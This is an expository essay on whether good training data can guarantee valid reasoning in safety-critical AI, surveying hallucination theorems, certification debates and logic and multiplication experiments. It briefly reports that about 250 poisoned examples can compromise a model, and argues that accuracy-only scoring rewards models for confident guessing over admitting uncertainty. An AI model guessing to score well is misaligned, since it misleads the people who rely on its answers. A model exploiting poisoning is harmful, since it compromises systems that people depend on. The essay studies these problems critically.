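# Verifying the reasoning of safety-critical AI when good training data is not enough

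## What the training-data claim says and what valid reasoning requires

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage, such as car brakes, aircraft flight controls or the shutdown system of a nuclear plant. For decades engineers have justified the software in these systems in much the same way. They write down what the system must do, trace each requirement into the code, and then verify the system, which means showing that it meets its specification. Validation is the related task of showing that the specification and the system serve the real need.

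Machine learning upsets this routine because nobody writes the rules that a learned system follows. A training procedure derives them from examples. Some engineers and vendors have therefore concluded that the examples are what needs checking. They hold that a system trained on good enough data will reason correctly, so certifying the data can replace certifying the system. This is attractive because people can audit a data set, at least by sampling it, but can make little sense of the millions or billions of numbers inside a trained model.

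How much the question matters depends on what the system does. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a thread on the System Safety mailing list, Les Chambers (2025) describes asking chatbots about Paris Metro connections and the reverse gear of a rented Citroën. He does not much mind hallucinations (plausible outputs that are false or unsupported by the input) there, because he can compare several chatbots or ask a person. He worries instead about a self-driving car coming towards him at a relative speed of 200 km/h.

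### From examples to behaviour

A model, in machine learning, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Take a model that should give the daily dose of a medicine from a child's weight. Its developers collect n examples, each pairing a weight xᵢ with the correct dose yᵢ, and look for parameter values θ that make the average error small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's answer for the i-th weight, and the loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the answer gets further from yᵢ. The usual search method is gradient descent, which computes which small change in the parameters would reduce L fastest, makes that change, and repeats many times. The formula contains only the weights on the list, so the function's output at any other weight is a by-product of fitting those.

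The training distribution is the range and frequency of cases from which the training examples came. A model generalises when it also does well on cases that were not in its training data, and overfits when it has instead matched accidental features of the examples. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives a medical example. If most of the positive examples came from one hospital, a model meant to find anomalies in X-ray images might learn to detect the hospital's name printed on them. This could happen even if every label in the data set were correct.

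A large language model applies the same method to text. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, describes such models as algorithms that predict the most likely next word, or part of a word, from the preceding text, using probabilities learned from huge volumes of text. To write a paragraph, the model predicts one piece, adds it to the text, and then uses the longer text to predict the next piece. After the initial training, developers usually train the model further on sample answers and with rewards for good responses.

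A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer, such as the steps of a calculation. The model produces it by next-word prediction, like the rest of its output. It writes "therefore" because the word is a likely continuation, which doesn't guarantee that the next sentence follows from the previous ones.

### A right dose from wrong steps

Suppose a medicine's daily dose is 30 mg per kilogram of body weight, given in two equal parts, and a child weighs 20 kg. The correct daily dose is 20 × 30 = 600 mg, so each part is 300 mg. Suppose a language model instead writes that 20 kg at 30 mg per kilogram makes 1,200 mg a day, that half of 1,200 mg is 300 mg, and that the nurse should give 300 mg. Both calculations are wrong, but the final dose is correct because the first error doubles the figure and the second halves it.

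This model passes a test that checks only the final number. If the prescription changes to a single daily dose, only the doubling remains, and the model answers 1,200 mg instead of the correct 600 mg.

True training data, true premises, true output and valid inference are different things, though people often confuse them. In this example, every worked calculation in the training set may have been correct, and neither of the model's errors need have been copied from it. The model's output was true by luck, since its inference was not valid. An inference is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. Valid inference can also lead to a false output. If a clerk mistakenly enters the child's weight as 40 kg, a model can reason validly to 1,200 mg a day and 600 mg a dose, and the child receives twice the right amount.

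Finally, reasoning is faithful when the stated steps reflect what actually produced the answer. A model might print flawless working for the 20 kg child even though its figure of 300 mg came from an association between that weight and that dose in its training text. An examiner could begin to suspect this only by changing the weight or the written steps and checking whether the answer changed as it should.

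The distinction matters for safety work because of untested cases. Valid steps from true premises always give a true conclusion, even in cases nobody has tried. A record of right answers is, by itself, evidence only about cases similar to those in the record. Faithfulness matters in practice because a reviewer who reads a chain of thought is checking the system's reasoning only if the text reflects it.

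ChatGPT showed two of these faults when Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (*ChatGPT is on the Horizon*, 2023) asked it to analyse a road accident report. It hallucinated a semi-truck that had nothing to do with the report. It also concluded that the driver had violated section 22350 of the California Vehicle Code, a conclusion the researchers call hasty and without solid foundation. The driver might have violated that section, but this does not follow from the report.

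### The claim at its strongest

The best case for certifying data starts from the premise that a learned system's behaviour comes from its training data. If those data contain only correct examples, including correct reasoning, and cover the conditions of use in the right proportions, training will bring the system's errors on them close to zero. Since the examples represent the conditions of use, the system will be just as accurate in service, so certifying the data in effect certifies the reasoning. Most of the dispute concerns the step from accuracy on the examples to accuracy everywhere that matters.

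None of the people and firms arguing for data quality in the sources considered here sets out this whole chain, and they differ a good deal in how far they go. Zheng and colleagues are the most cautious. They make training-data quality "a priority" for securing reliability and reducing hallucination in traffic-safety applications, but they don't promise that it will eliminate errors. They want careful control of how closely the data match real conditions. They also concede that no prepared data set, however large, can cover every situation, and they recommend that human experts check generated text.

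IntraFind, a German software company, makes a stronger claim about its product iFinder, which lets staff search their organisation's documents and uses a language model to write answers from them. According to the product data sheet, *Datenblatt iFinder*, the model draws on the organisation's own data and therefore carries no danger of hallucinating as ChatGPT does. These data are mainly documents retrieved in response to a user's question, so the claim is more about good input than good training. But the reasoning is similar, because it assumes that a model given sound data will not fabricate answers. In slides for a March 2025 webinar, IntraFind (2025) claimed only that retrieval massively reduces the probability of wrong answers, which is much easier to defend.

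In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military uses of AI, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) report that the German armed forces already use iFinder, and they dispute the data sheet's version of the claim. They call the promise of no hallucinations almost certainly false, because a language model generates the most plausible next pieces of text, and nothing ensures that plausible text is true or even matches the organisation's documents. They grant that training and running the system entirely on verified data would help make its output more accurate.

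Wood and colleagues go further and call every output of a language model a hallucination, some of which happen to be true. The mechanism does not support that claim, and using the word this way makes it useless to engineers, who need to tell false outputs from true ones. Next-word prediction does not guarantee true outputs, but that does not mean a model must err often, or that better data could not make errors very rare. Answering those questions takes mathematics and measurement.

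### The exchange between Chambers and Ladkin

In the July 2025 thread, Chambers proposed basing certification on training data. He started with a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a former leader of Tesla's Autopilot work, that neural networks there had gradually taken over functions of the hand-written code, such as stitching several camera images into one. Chambers thought the replacement of code by what he called LLMs could not be stopped, though the camera example concerns neural networks more generally. He asked how engineers could protect the public when their methods, developed over fifty years, all assume procedural code.

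The safety specialist Peter Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, rejected the premise. He replied that most of the industries he knows have standards for safety-critical software, and he cited DO-178C for avionics, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 61508 for industrial plant. None of his acquaintances working on the next edition of IEC 61508 saw any way for a deep neural network to meet its software requirements. He thought code written by a language model would not meet them either, because the standard has more than fifty documentation requirements for software and nobody would accept a model's own statement that it had fulfilled them. Ellims (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, added that legally binding United Nations rules on brakes and steering already require manufacturers to show licensing bodies specific engineering documents.

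Chambers answered the next day. He recalled that in the plants of his early career, a separate monitoring system could bring a misbehaving controller to a safe state because simple instruments reliably showed what the reactor was doing. A car has no such independent reading, because interpreting the video takes another AI. In his second post in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), Chambers therefore suggested certifying safety-critical language models by measures such as the volume and diversity of context of their training data and their anomaly-free hours in a simulator. He expected requirements specifications, test plans and safety cases to fade away, which he called sad.

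Ladkin wrote before this proposal appeared, so his argument bears on it only indirectly. It shows that good training data is not enough for a trained network to meet the standards he names, but it does not show that such a network would be unsafe. A supporter of data certification could reply that the standards must change. Work on that was already under way when Ladkin wrote, and he pointed to ISO/IEC 22440, a document on using neural networks in an encapsulated form inside critical systems. The Serbian standards institute's entry for *ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 ED1*, the part with examples of application, shows that it was still a draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

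Chambers soon stopped treating his own suggestion as a solution. By October, in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Chambers (2025) was calling attempts to write functional safety standards for AI driving systems "fruitless" because not even the developers fully understand how the systems work. He now wrote that the most effective way to manage the risk was to remove the AI, though he still hoped for "Gold Standard" networks one day.

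His July proposal also has a gap, because the volume and diversity of training data don't show whether the data are correct. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned examples, planted by an attacker, were enough to compromise a model, though they would barely change the total count of training examples.

### Training data as a specification

Adelard's report for the nuclear regulator gives a fuller account of what training data do, and part of it supports the case for certifying them. Conventional assurance assumes a complete specification that defines the right behaviour for every input, but developers tend to use machine learning when they don't have one. They may be able to say only that the system should identify humans in an image, so they collect images labelled with the right answers and train the system on them. In Adelard's account, the training data then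 become the specification of the learned component. The safety consultancy exida likewise tells assessors, in slides from 2025, that training data specify the behaviour of an AI model.

If that is right, scrutinizing the data is as necessary as reviewing a written specification would be. But a list of examples specifies the wanted behaviour only for the inputs it contains.

The dosing model shows how open. Let the training set hold three correct examples: 300 mg a day at 10 kg, 600 mg at 20 kg and 900 mg at 30 kg. The intended rule is f(w) = 30w, where w is the weight in kilograms. But consider

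g(w) = 30w + 0.2(w − 10)(w − 20)(w − 30)

At each of the three training weights one bracket is zero, so g agrees with f and has the same perfect score. For a 25 kg child, g gives 675 mg instead of 750 mg, and for a 40 kg child it gives 2,400 mg, double the right dose. A fourth example at 40 kg would rule out g, but adding the bracket (w − 40) gives another function that fits all four. The same construction works for any finite list of distinct weights that leaves some weights out.

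Training procedures favour some of the functions that fit the data over others, and defenders of good data can fairly point out that a procedure favouring simple functions would probably settle on 30w. But this preference comes from the design of the model and the training procedure, so an auditor who certifies only the data has not examined it.

According to Adelard, learned components can be harder to test and repair than ordinary software. Testers of ordinary software concentrate on boundary values, such as the largest permitted input, because they understand the program well enough to predict what happens in between. This can fail with learned components, where Adelard notes defects far from any expected edge case. Fixing a known error is also difficult because retraining on additional examples can change the component's behaviour across all inputs, including those it previously handled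 well. Engineers therefore have to repeat the tests.

Adelard's point about missing specifications applies most strongly to perception, where nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a person. In arithmetic and logic, a correct step can be defined exactly, but a training set still contains only some examples of that definition. A model can match every example and follow a different rule elsewhere, as g does.

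### What good data secure, and two forms of the claim

Data quality still matters. Adelard expects the justification of the data sets to be a core part of any safety argument for a learned component, and asks for data that are relevant to the application, trustworthy, and sufficient in amount and coverage. The EU's AI Act includes data governance among its requirements for high-risk systems. Adelard holds that developers gain real confidence that a system will meet its requirements in service if they draw their training and test data from the same distribution it will meet there. More data also generally improve performance, with diminishing returns.

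Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the benefit in a small experiment. They took an object detector that performed poorly on unusual scenes, such as a white car in snow, and trained it further on synthetic images of such scenes. Its score out of 100 rose from 24.3 to 35.8 for the white car and from 19.2 to 34.7 for a blue truck under the sky. The exact figures are weak evidence because the experiment used only twenty real images, split between training and testing, and the detector still performed poorly after the further training.

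A data set that mirrors normal operation contains few accidents and sensor failures, which are when operators of a nuclear plant rely most on a safety function. Developers can add examples of events such as leaks so that the system learns to detect them, but then the data no longer match how often those events occur in normal service. Adelard accepts that no data set will be perfect. It also judges that a learned component cannot at present be as reliable as conventional software, but it would allow one where the wider system can tolerate its failures and the overall risk falls. This is the consultants' expert judgement, which they did not test by experiment.

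The claim about training data therefore has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that more accurate, more relevant and broader data reduce false outputs and invalid steps. Zheng and colleagues, Adelard, and IntraFind in its webinar all accept something like this. The strong version is that good data guarantee valid inference throughout the system's conditions of use, so certifying the data can replace examining the model. IntraFind's data sheet comes closest to this version, though the sheet is about hallucination and retrieved documents. Chambers's proposal falls somewhere between the two, because he would also count simulator hours and never promised a guarantee.

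Showing that errors fall as training data improve supports the weak form of the claim but does not settle the strong one. A single invalid step by a model trained on data that met the agreed standard would refute the strong form's guarantee. But if its defenders can respond to every failure by deciding afterwards that the data were not good enough, no result could count against the claim, and a certifier would have nothing to check. To be usable, the strong form must state in advance what "good enough" means, in terms an auditor can apply before the system enters service.

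## What mathematical theory says about error-free training data

Unlike experimenters, mathematicians can test the strong form of the claim by assuming perfect training data and working out what follows. Several groups have done this since 2024. Their negative results all concern models that learn only from true examples, so bad data cannot explain the errors.

### Writing a text and judging one

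In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compared writing a correct text with judging whether a given text is correct. They proved that a model that would judge badly must also make errors when it writes. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

Their setting is a finite set X of plausible texts, divided into the set V of valid texts and the set E of errors. "Valid" here means only that a text contains no error, and does not refer to valid inference. The training distribution p assigns each text a probability, and p(E) = 0 because the training data contain no errors. A base model, a language model that has had only its initial training, assigns each text x a probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err = p̂(E), is the probability that it generates a text from E.

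For the judging task, which the authors call Is-It-Valid, imagine an examiner who tosses a fair coin. On heads she draws a text from the training distribution, and on tails she picks an error at random, with each error equally likely. A judge has to tell which she did. Any base model can do this job by a simple rule: accept a text if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv. For any base model and any error-free training distribution, Kalai and colleagues prove that

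err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts and δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts that the rule accepts. So δ is the gap between how often the model writes texts from A and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The proof treats wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected texts separately. If the rule accepts an error, the model writes that error with probability above 1/|E|, while the examiner presents it with probability 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The valid texts that the rule rejects have total probability r in the training distribution and add r/2 to err_iiv. The model writes rejected texts with a total probability of at least r − δ. At most |V|/|E| of that falls on valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on rejected errors, and adding the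 two cases gives the bound.

When the model responds to prompts, |V|/|E| becomes max|V_c|/min|E_c|, the largest number of valid responses to any prompt c divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt.

The bound is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues treat a small δ as a form of calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Initial training tends to produce this calibration, because if the model wrote texts from A too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its training score. Later training with rewards can undo it, so Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but its δ is large.

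### Birthdays that appear once

The bound gives a high error rate only for texts that a model cannot judge well. Statements about people's birthdays are a natural example because no rule connects a person's name with a date. Kalai and colleagues model such arbitrary facts by drawing the correct answer to each question at random, independently of the others.

Suppose the training data contain N = 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all true, and a fifth of the statements are about people whose birthday appears exactly once. This fraction is the singleton rate, sr = 0.2. The share of a sample that occurs only once approximates the probability that the next draw will be something not in the sample, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Roughly a fifth of further birthday questions from the same source will therefore be about people whose birthday is missing from the data. A model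 that answers one of these questions with a date is guessing among 365 days and will be wrong 364 times in 365.

For arbitrary facts, the authors prove that any training algorithm satisfies, with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

There are 364 wrong dates for each person, and the 2 stands for the two acceptable replies, the right date and "I don't know". With δ = 0 the bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. A calibrated algorithm described in the same paper memorises the dates in the data and guesses the rest, abstaining as often as the training source does. Its error rate is at most about 20.1% here, so the singleton rate predicts the errors closely. The lower bound needs a lot of data to be useful. With the same singleton rate and only a million statements it drops to about 7.7%, and with ten thousand it is below zero and therefore uninformative.

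Every statement in this data set was true, so an auditor who checked only for truth would have passed it. An auditor could also compute the singleton rate. For facts of this kind, that rate is a better measure than the volume of data, which Chambers proposed to certify. If the developers added statements until nearly everyone appeared several times, the singleton rate would fall, and so would the bound.

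Unlike birthdays, doses at different weights follow one rule, so the dosing model of the previous section can work out the dose at 25 kg from examples at other weights. The birthday theorem assumes that a model cannot make such inferences, so it has no bearing on whether a model will reason validly from rules.

### Complete data and an inadequate model

A smaller example from the same paper is a stronger argument against certifying data alone. It uses two sentence openings, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", whose correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two words before it. Both openings end in "out of", so the model must make the same prediction for both. If it writes "her" with probability a and "his" otherwise, it errs on the first opening with probability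 1 − a and on the second with probability a. If the two openings are equally common, the average error rate is one half whatever a is.

The fault in this case comes from a limit on what this type of model can represent. The training data is complete, adding to it would not help, and no audit of it would reveal the fault.

Modern language models use much more context than the previous two words, but Kalai and colleagues think a similar fault explains some of their mistakes. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes a long chain of thought, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two had similar training data, and so infer that the difference comes from the model. This is weaker evidence than the trigram proof because they did not control the training.

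### Grading that rewards guesses

Developers can train a base model further to reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues offer a second argument for why models still guess, based on the tests developers use to compare them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right birthday, guessing earns an average of 1/365 of a point and abstaining earns zero. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best policy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

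"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and scoring a correct answer as 1 point, an abstention as 0, and a wrong answer as −t/(1 − t). An answer that is correct with probability q then has an expected score of q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t), which is positive only when q exceeds t. With t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and the model does better to abstain.

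The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, published in *Nature*), takes its title from this argument. The incentive clearly exists, but how much of the hallucination in current models it explains is an empirical question. The 2025 paper bases its case on the survey of tests and does not compare the same model trained under both scoring rules. If the paper is right, the incentive is another source of error outside the training data.

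### A question for every model to get wrong

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) ask whether any training procedure could produce a model that is right about everything. They treat a model as a computable function, a program that returns an output for every input. A ground truth f assigns one correct output to each input, and the training examples are pairs (s, f(s)), all correct. A model hallucinates with respect to f if it still gets at least one input wrong, however many of these examples it has trained on. This definition of "hallucination" is much broader than the usual one, because any mismatch with f counts.

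Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to compare the sizes of infinite sets. It starts with a list of all possible questions and a list of all the models under consideration, counting each model separately after no training examples, after one, after two and so on. The table shows the first four rows and columns, with invented numbers as outputs.

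| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 2 | **5** | 5 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 7 | **9** | 3 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 | **6** |
| Ground truth f | 5 | 6 | 10 | 7 |

Each entry in the bottom row is the bold number above it plus one. Model 0 is therefore wrong about s₀, model 1 about s₁, and so on. A model may still be right about other questions, as model 0 is about s₁. The training examples do not prevent these errors, because the rows are numbered so that a model trained on the first j questions is always in row j or a later one. The question it is certain to get wrong therefore always comes after those it was trained on.

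To make each model err infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose f(sᵢ) to differ from the outputs of models 0 through i. Model 2, for example, is then wrong about s₂ and every later question. The argument covers any list of models that a program could generate, including a list of just one model.

The proof takes the models as given and then constructs an f that they get wrong. If the task is chosen first, the result can be quite different. For example, if the task is to multiply a weight by 30, a program that does the multiplication is right about every weight. The theorem rules out a universal learner that masters every computable task from examples, but it leaves open whether a model trained for one particular task must err.

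Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that, without aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases and human control, language models cannot make any safety-critical decision automatically. They call this a direct corollary. It may be good advice, but it does not follow, because the question that a model gets wrong may never arise in a car or a hospital.

Their list of problems that are too hard for language models is more relevant to reasoning. It includes deciding whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, which no program can do in every case. So no training data, however good, could produce a model that always answers this question correctly. But a program can search for a proof and assert that the conclusion follows only when it has found one. All its assertions then rest on valid inference, though it leaves some questions unanswered.

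### How many errors and how often

A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail extremely rarely. Suppose questions of length n come up with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the model gets every question longer than 30 wrong. The chance that it is asked one of these questions is 1/2³⁰, or about one in a billion.

The best mathematical support for the data-quality claim is a theorem that builds on this observation. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved that, with enough training data of sufficient quality and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be made as small as one likes, even where the diagonal argument guarantees that some errors exist. They conclude that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

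The guarantee does not support certifying data alone, since the algorithm must also be suitable. It also concerns probability under a given distribution of inputs, and Suzuki and colleagues accept that the importance of very improbable errors depends on the application. In a nuclear plant, the accidents are the improbable inputs. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, applies a standard upper bound from learning theory with the same restriction. Under this bound, the hallucination rate on new inputs exceeds the rate on the training cases by at most a penalty that shrinks with more training cases and grows with the model's complexity. This penalty is hard to calculate for large networks, and Gumaan calls the bound mostly conceptual.

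### Statements beyond the corpus

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined whether developers could solve the problem by collecting more data, as the birthday theorem might suggest. They used a framework that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala introduced in 2024, in which a source such as Wikipedia contains a set of facts, the training corpus is a random sample from that source, and any statement absent from the source counts as a hallucination. Das and Srivastava define a model's innovation rate, g(U), as the probability that it produces a statement from U, the set of statements absent from its corpus. The hallucination rate, g(H), is the probability that it produces a statement absent from the source.

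They make two assumptions. The source contains at most K facts, a tiny number compared with all possible statements. And given the corpus, all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. Each unseen statement then has a chance of at most K/|U| of being true, so on average at most that share of the model's innovations can be true. From this average they derive a bound which, at 99% confidence, reads

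g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − 100K/|U|)

If K/|U| is one in a million, at least 99.99% of the model's innovations are hallucinations. A model that innovates 10% of the time would hallucinate at least 9.999% of the time.

Unlike Kalai and Vempala's corresponding bound, this formula does not include the number of documents in the corpus. With the same figures, their bound places no limit on the hallucination rate once the corpus reaches about ten thousand documents. They could remove the document count only by adding an assumption that Das and Srivastava do not need. More data alone therefore cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates. But a larger corpus may make the model innovate less, and the bound allows the hallucination rate to fall too.

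The result depends entirely on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which excludes reasoning. Suppose "17 + 25 = 42" and "17 + 25 = 43" are both missing from the corpus. Under the assumption, a model that has seen thousands of other correct sums has no more reason to write one than the other. A valid conclusion that nobody had written down before would be an innovation, and therefore almost certainly false according to the theorem. Das and Srivastava also prove a version in which some unseen statements may be up to r times more likely than average to be facts. With the figures above, the 99% bound already vanishes at r = 10,000, and the difference in likelihood between true and false sums is far greater than that.

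They also trained small word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the innovation rate tracked the hallucination rate judged by a human and four language models. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, which has little to do with whether it is true.

### Errors at a limited rate

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study a game between a teacher and a learner. The teacher secretly picks a language, here any infinite set of strings, from a collection the learner knows. At every step the teacher reveals one new string of the language, never a wrong one, and eventually reveals them all. Each time, the learner must produce a string in the language that the teacher has not yet shown. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that if the collection is countable, meaning its languages can be numbered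 1, 2, 3 and so on, some learner makes only finitely many errors.

The 2026 paper considers collections for which this fails, and allows infinitely many errors as long as their long-run share of the steps is at most β. In the simplest construction, the strings sit in an infinite tree where every node has two children and a node at depth d holds d strings. A language consists of all the strings along one infinite path down from the root. Once the teacher shows a string from some node, the learner can safely produce another from the same node. It risks an error only when the teacher has used up the node. The first 100 nodes on a path hold 5,050 strings, so the learner has risked an error on at most 100 of the first 5,050 steps, or 2%. After 500,500 steps the figure is at most 1,000, or 0.2%, and the share keeps falling towards zero. But the errors never stop, because each time a node runs out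 the teacher can continue down the branch that the learner did not guess.

Panigrahi and colleagues also show that for every β above 0, up to and including 1, there is a collection of languages for which the lowest error rate any learner can achieve is β. For the collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers, a teacher can prevent any given learner from ever producing a correct string. In all these cases the examples are error-free, and the learner's error rate depends on how the possible languages are related.

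These results have limited relevance to engineering because the hard collections are all uncountable. Computer programs can be numbered, so the languages they can define form a countable collection, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive theorem holds for that collection. But the theorem is little help to a certifier, because it doesn't limit how late the last error can come, and the learner receives no signal that its last error has passed.

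### Abstaining, looking things up and checking

The most common reply to all these theorems is that a model can decline to answer. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, uses this reply to reject the view that hallucinations are inevitable, but grants that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) responds to the diagonal argument by objecting that "I don't know" differs from the ground truth but should not simply count as wrong. Xu and colleagues accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates, but add that if a model answers a question outside its training data, one can build a ground truth that makes the answer wrong.

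If a model can abstain, the theorems no longer show that false answers are unavoidable, but the model then leaves some questions unanswered. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between avoiding false answers and guaranteeing an answer over a large range of questions. Several models declined to answer about half of the factual questions in one benchmark, *KGHaluBench* (2026). Abstaining is less of a problem for a search assistant than for a self-driving car, which must do something at every moment and can abstain only if some other safe action is available.

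Outside tools help when they bring in information that the training examples lack. Xu and colleagues hold that their theorem does not apply to models with access to external knowledge. But a model with a fixed calculator attached is still a computable function, so the diagonal construction still applies to it. A model can escape the theorem by using a source that can supply correct answers about f itself. In the framework of Das and Srivastava, a database enlarges the corpus, and the combined system can still innovate beyond that larger corpus. They suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true could reduce hallucination even while a model continues to innovate.

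In the game of teacher and learner, a learner with a perfect checker would never err, because it could test candidate strings until one passed and produce only that one. If a checker blocked every false text from a base model, the 2025 bound would no longer apply, because the filtered system would no longer be calibrated. Such checkers exist for arithmetic, but there is no exact specification to check against for recognising people in images.

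### Which form of the claim fails

The strong form of the claim is false as a statement about data alone. The trigram example refutes it, because the data are true and complete and the model still errs half the time. The birthday theorem shows that a calibrated model trained on true data with gaps makes errors on unconnected facts, and the diagonal argument shows that good examples cannot produce a model that is right about every computable task.

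The weak form survives intact, and Suzuki and colleagues strengthen it. A narrower version of the strong form also survives. It claims that, for a limited task governed by known rules, training produces the rule if the model design and training procedure are certified along with the data. No theorem here contradicts that claim, and the results on birthdays and innovation cannot, since they assume that there is no rule to find. But this version gives up the idea that certifying the data can replace examining the model. Experiments on tasks with known rules are needed to test whether training really produces the rule, or something like the function g that only agrees with it on the examples.

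## Experiments that train models on clean data and test their inferences

In the dosing example, the function g matched the correct rule on every training case but not elsewhere. Researchers test whether real training produces functions like g by picking a task whose rule they know exactly and having a program generate the examples, so that every label is correct.

### Logic puzzles with true labels

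*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses short logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives facts such as "Alice is happy", rules such as "if happy and tired, then sad", and a query such as "Alice is sad". The model has to say whether the query follows. A program finds the correct answer by applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating until nothing new follows.

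The researchers trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They also worked out by hand a set of parameter values with which BERT solves every puzzle of this type. BERT can therefore represent the right answers, unlike the trigram model. It remained open whether training would find such values.

Zhang and colleagues generated puzzles with two programs. The rule-first program draws facts and rules at random and then computes which statements follow. The label-first program decides at random which statements will be true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Either program can produce any puzzle of this type, and each supplied 560,000 for training and testing.

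After training on rule-first puzzles, BERT correctly answered 95.5% of new rule-first puzzles that took six steps to solve, but only 57.3% of six-step label-first puzzles, where random guessing would give 50%. Training on both kinds together gave 95.6% on six-step puzzles from the same mixture, but a small change to the label-first program lowered the score to 55.2%. The rules of logic were the same throughout, so BERT must have learned something other than those rules.

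### A shortcut that works in training

The model learned, in part, to use the number of rules in a puzzle to predict the answer. The right answer is "true" for 49.9% of rule-first puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. This pattern follows from the logic of the puzzles, because adding a rule can make more statements provable but can never make a provable one unprovable. A model can therefore score 92.7% on the 80-rule puzzles without applying any rules, by always answering "true".

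Suppose a puzzle has one fact, that Alice is happy, and 80 rules that all require Alice to be tired. No rule concludes that she is tired, so none of them ever applies. The query "Alice is sad" does not follow, but the counting shortcut still gives "true", even though the model learned it from correct labels.

To check that BERT relied on the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced data set in which half the answers were "true" at every rule count up to 80. The model trained on the original puzzles scored 95.5% on the original six-step puzzles but 88.3% on those from the balanced set. Training on the balanced set instead raised the score on six-step label-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%.

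So better data helped, as the weak form of the claim predicts. But other features also help predict the answer, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules, and balancing them all would take a very large number of puzzles. Balancing the rule count alone meant generating 5.6 million puzzles and discarding most of them. To balance three features together, the researchers would have had to generate at least 55 times as many puzzles as they kept. A better generator might need fewer, but its designer would still have to know which features to balance. An auditor who checked that the labels were true and that every kind of puzzle could occur would have approved the original data.

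### Correct working as training data

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used multiplication to test whether a model learns more when its training data include correct reasoning as well as correct answers. The researchers first gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, further training on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with correct answers. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on long multiplication written out step by step.

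Some networks start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, a phenomenon called grokking. To check for this, Dziri and colleagues continued one training run for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, but saw no improvement on larger problems.

The researchers also checked the steps behind the correct answers. When GPT-3 multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a problem size absent from the added training data, 82.3% of its correct final answers came with at least one error in the steps. However, the experiment controlled only the added training. GPT-3 had already learned from a large body of other text, and the researchers suspect that it remembered some products from there.

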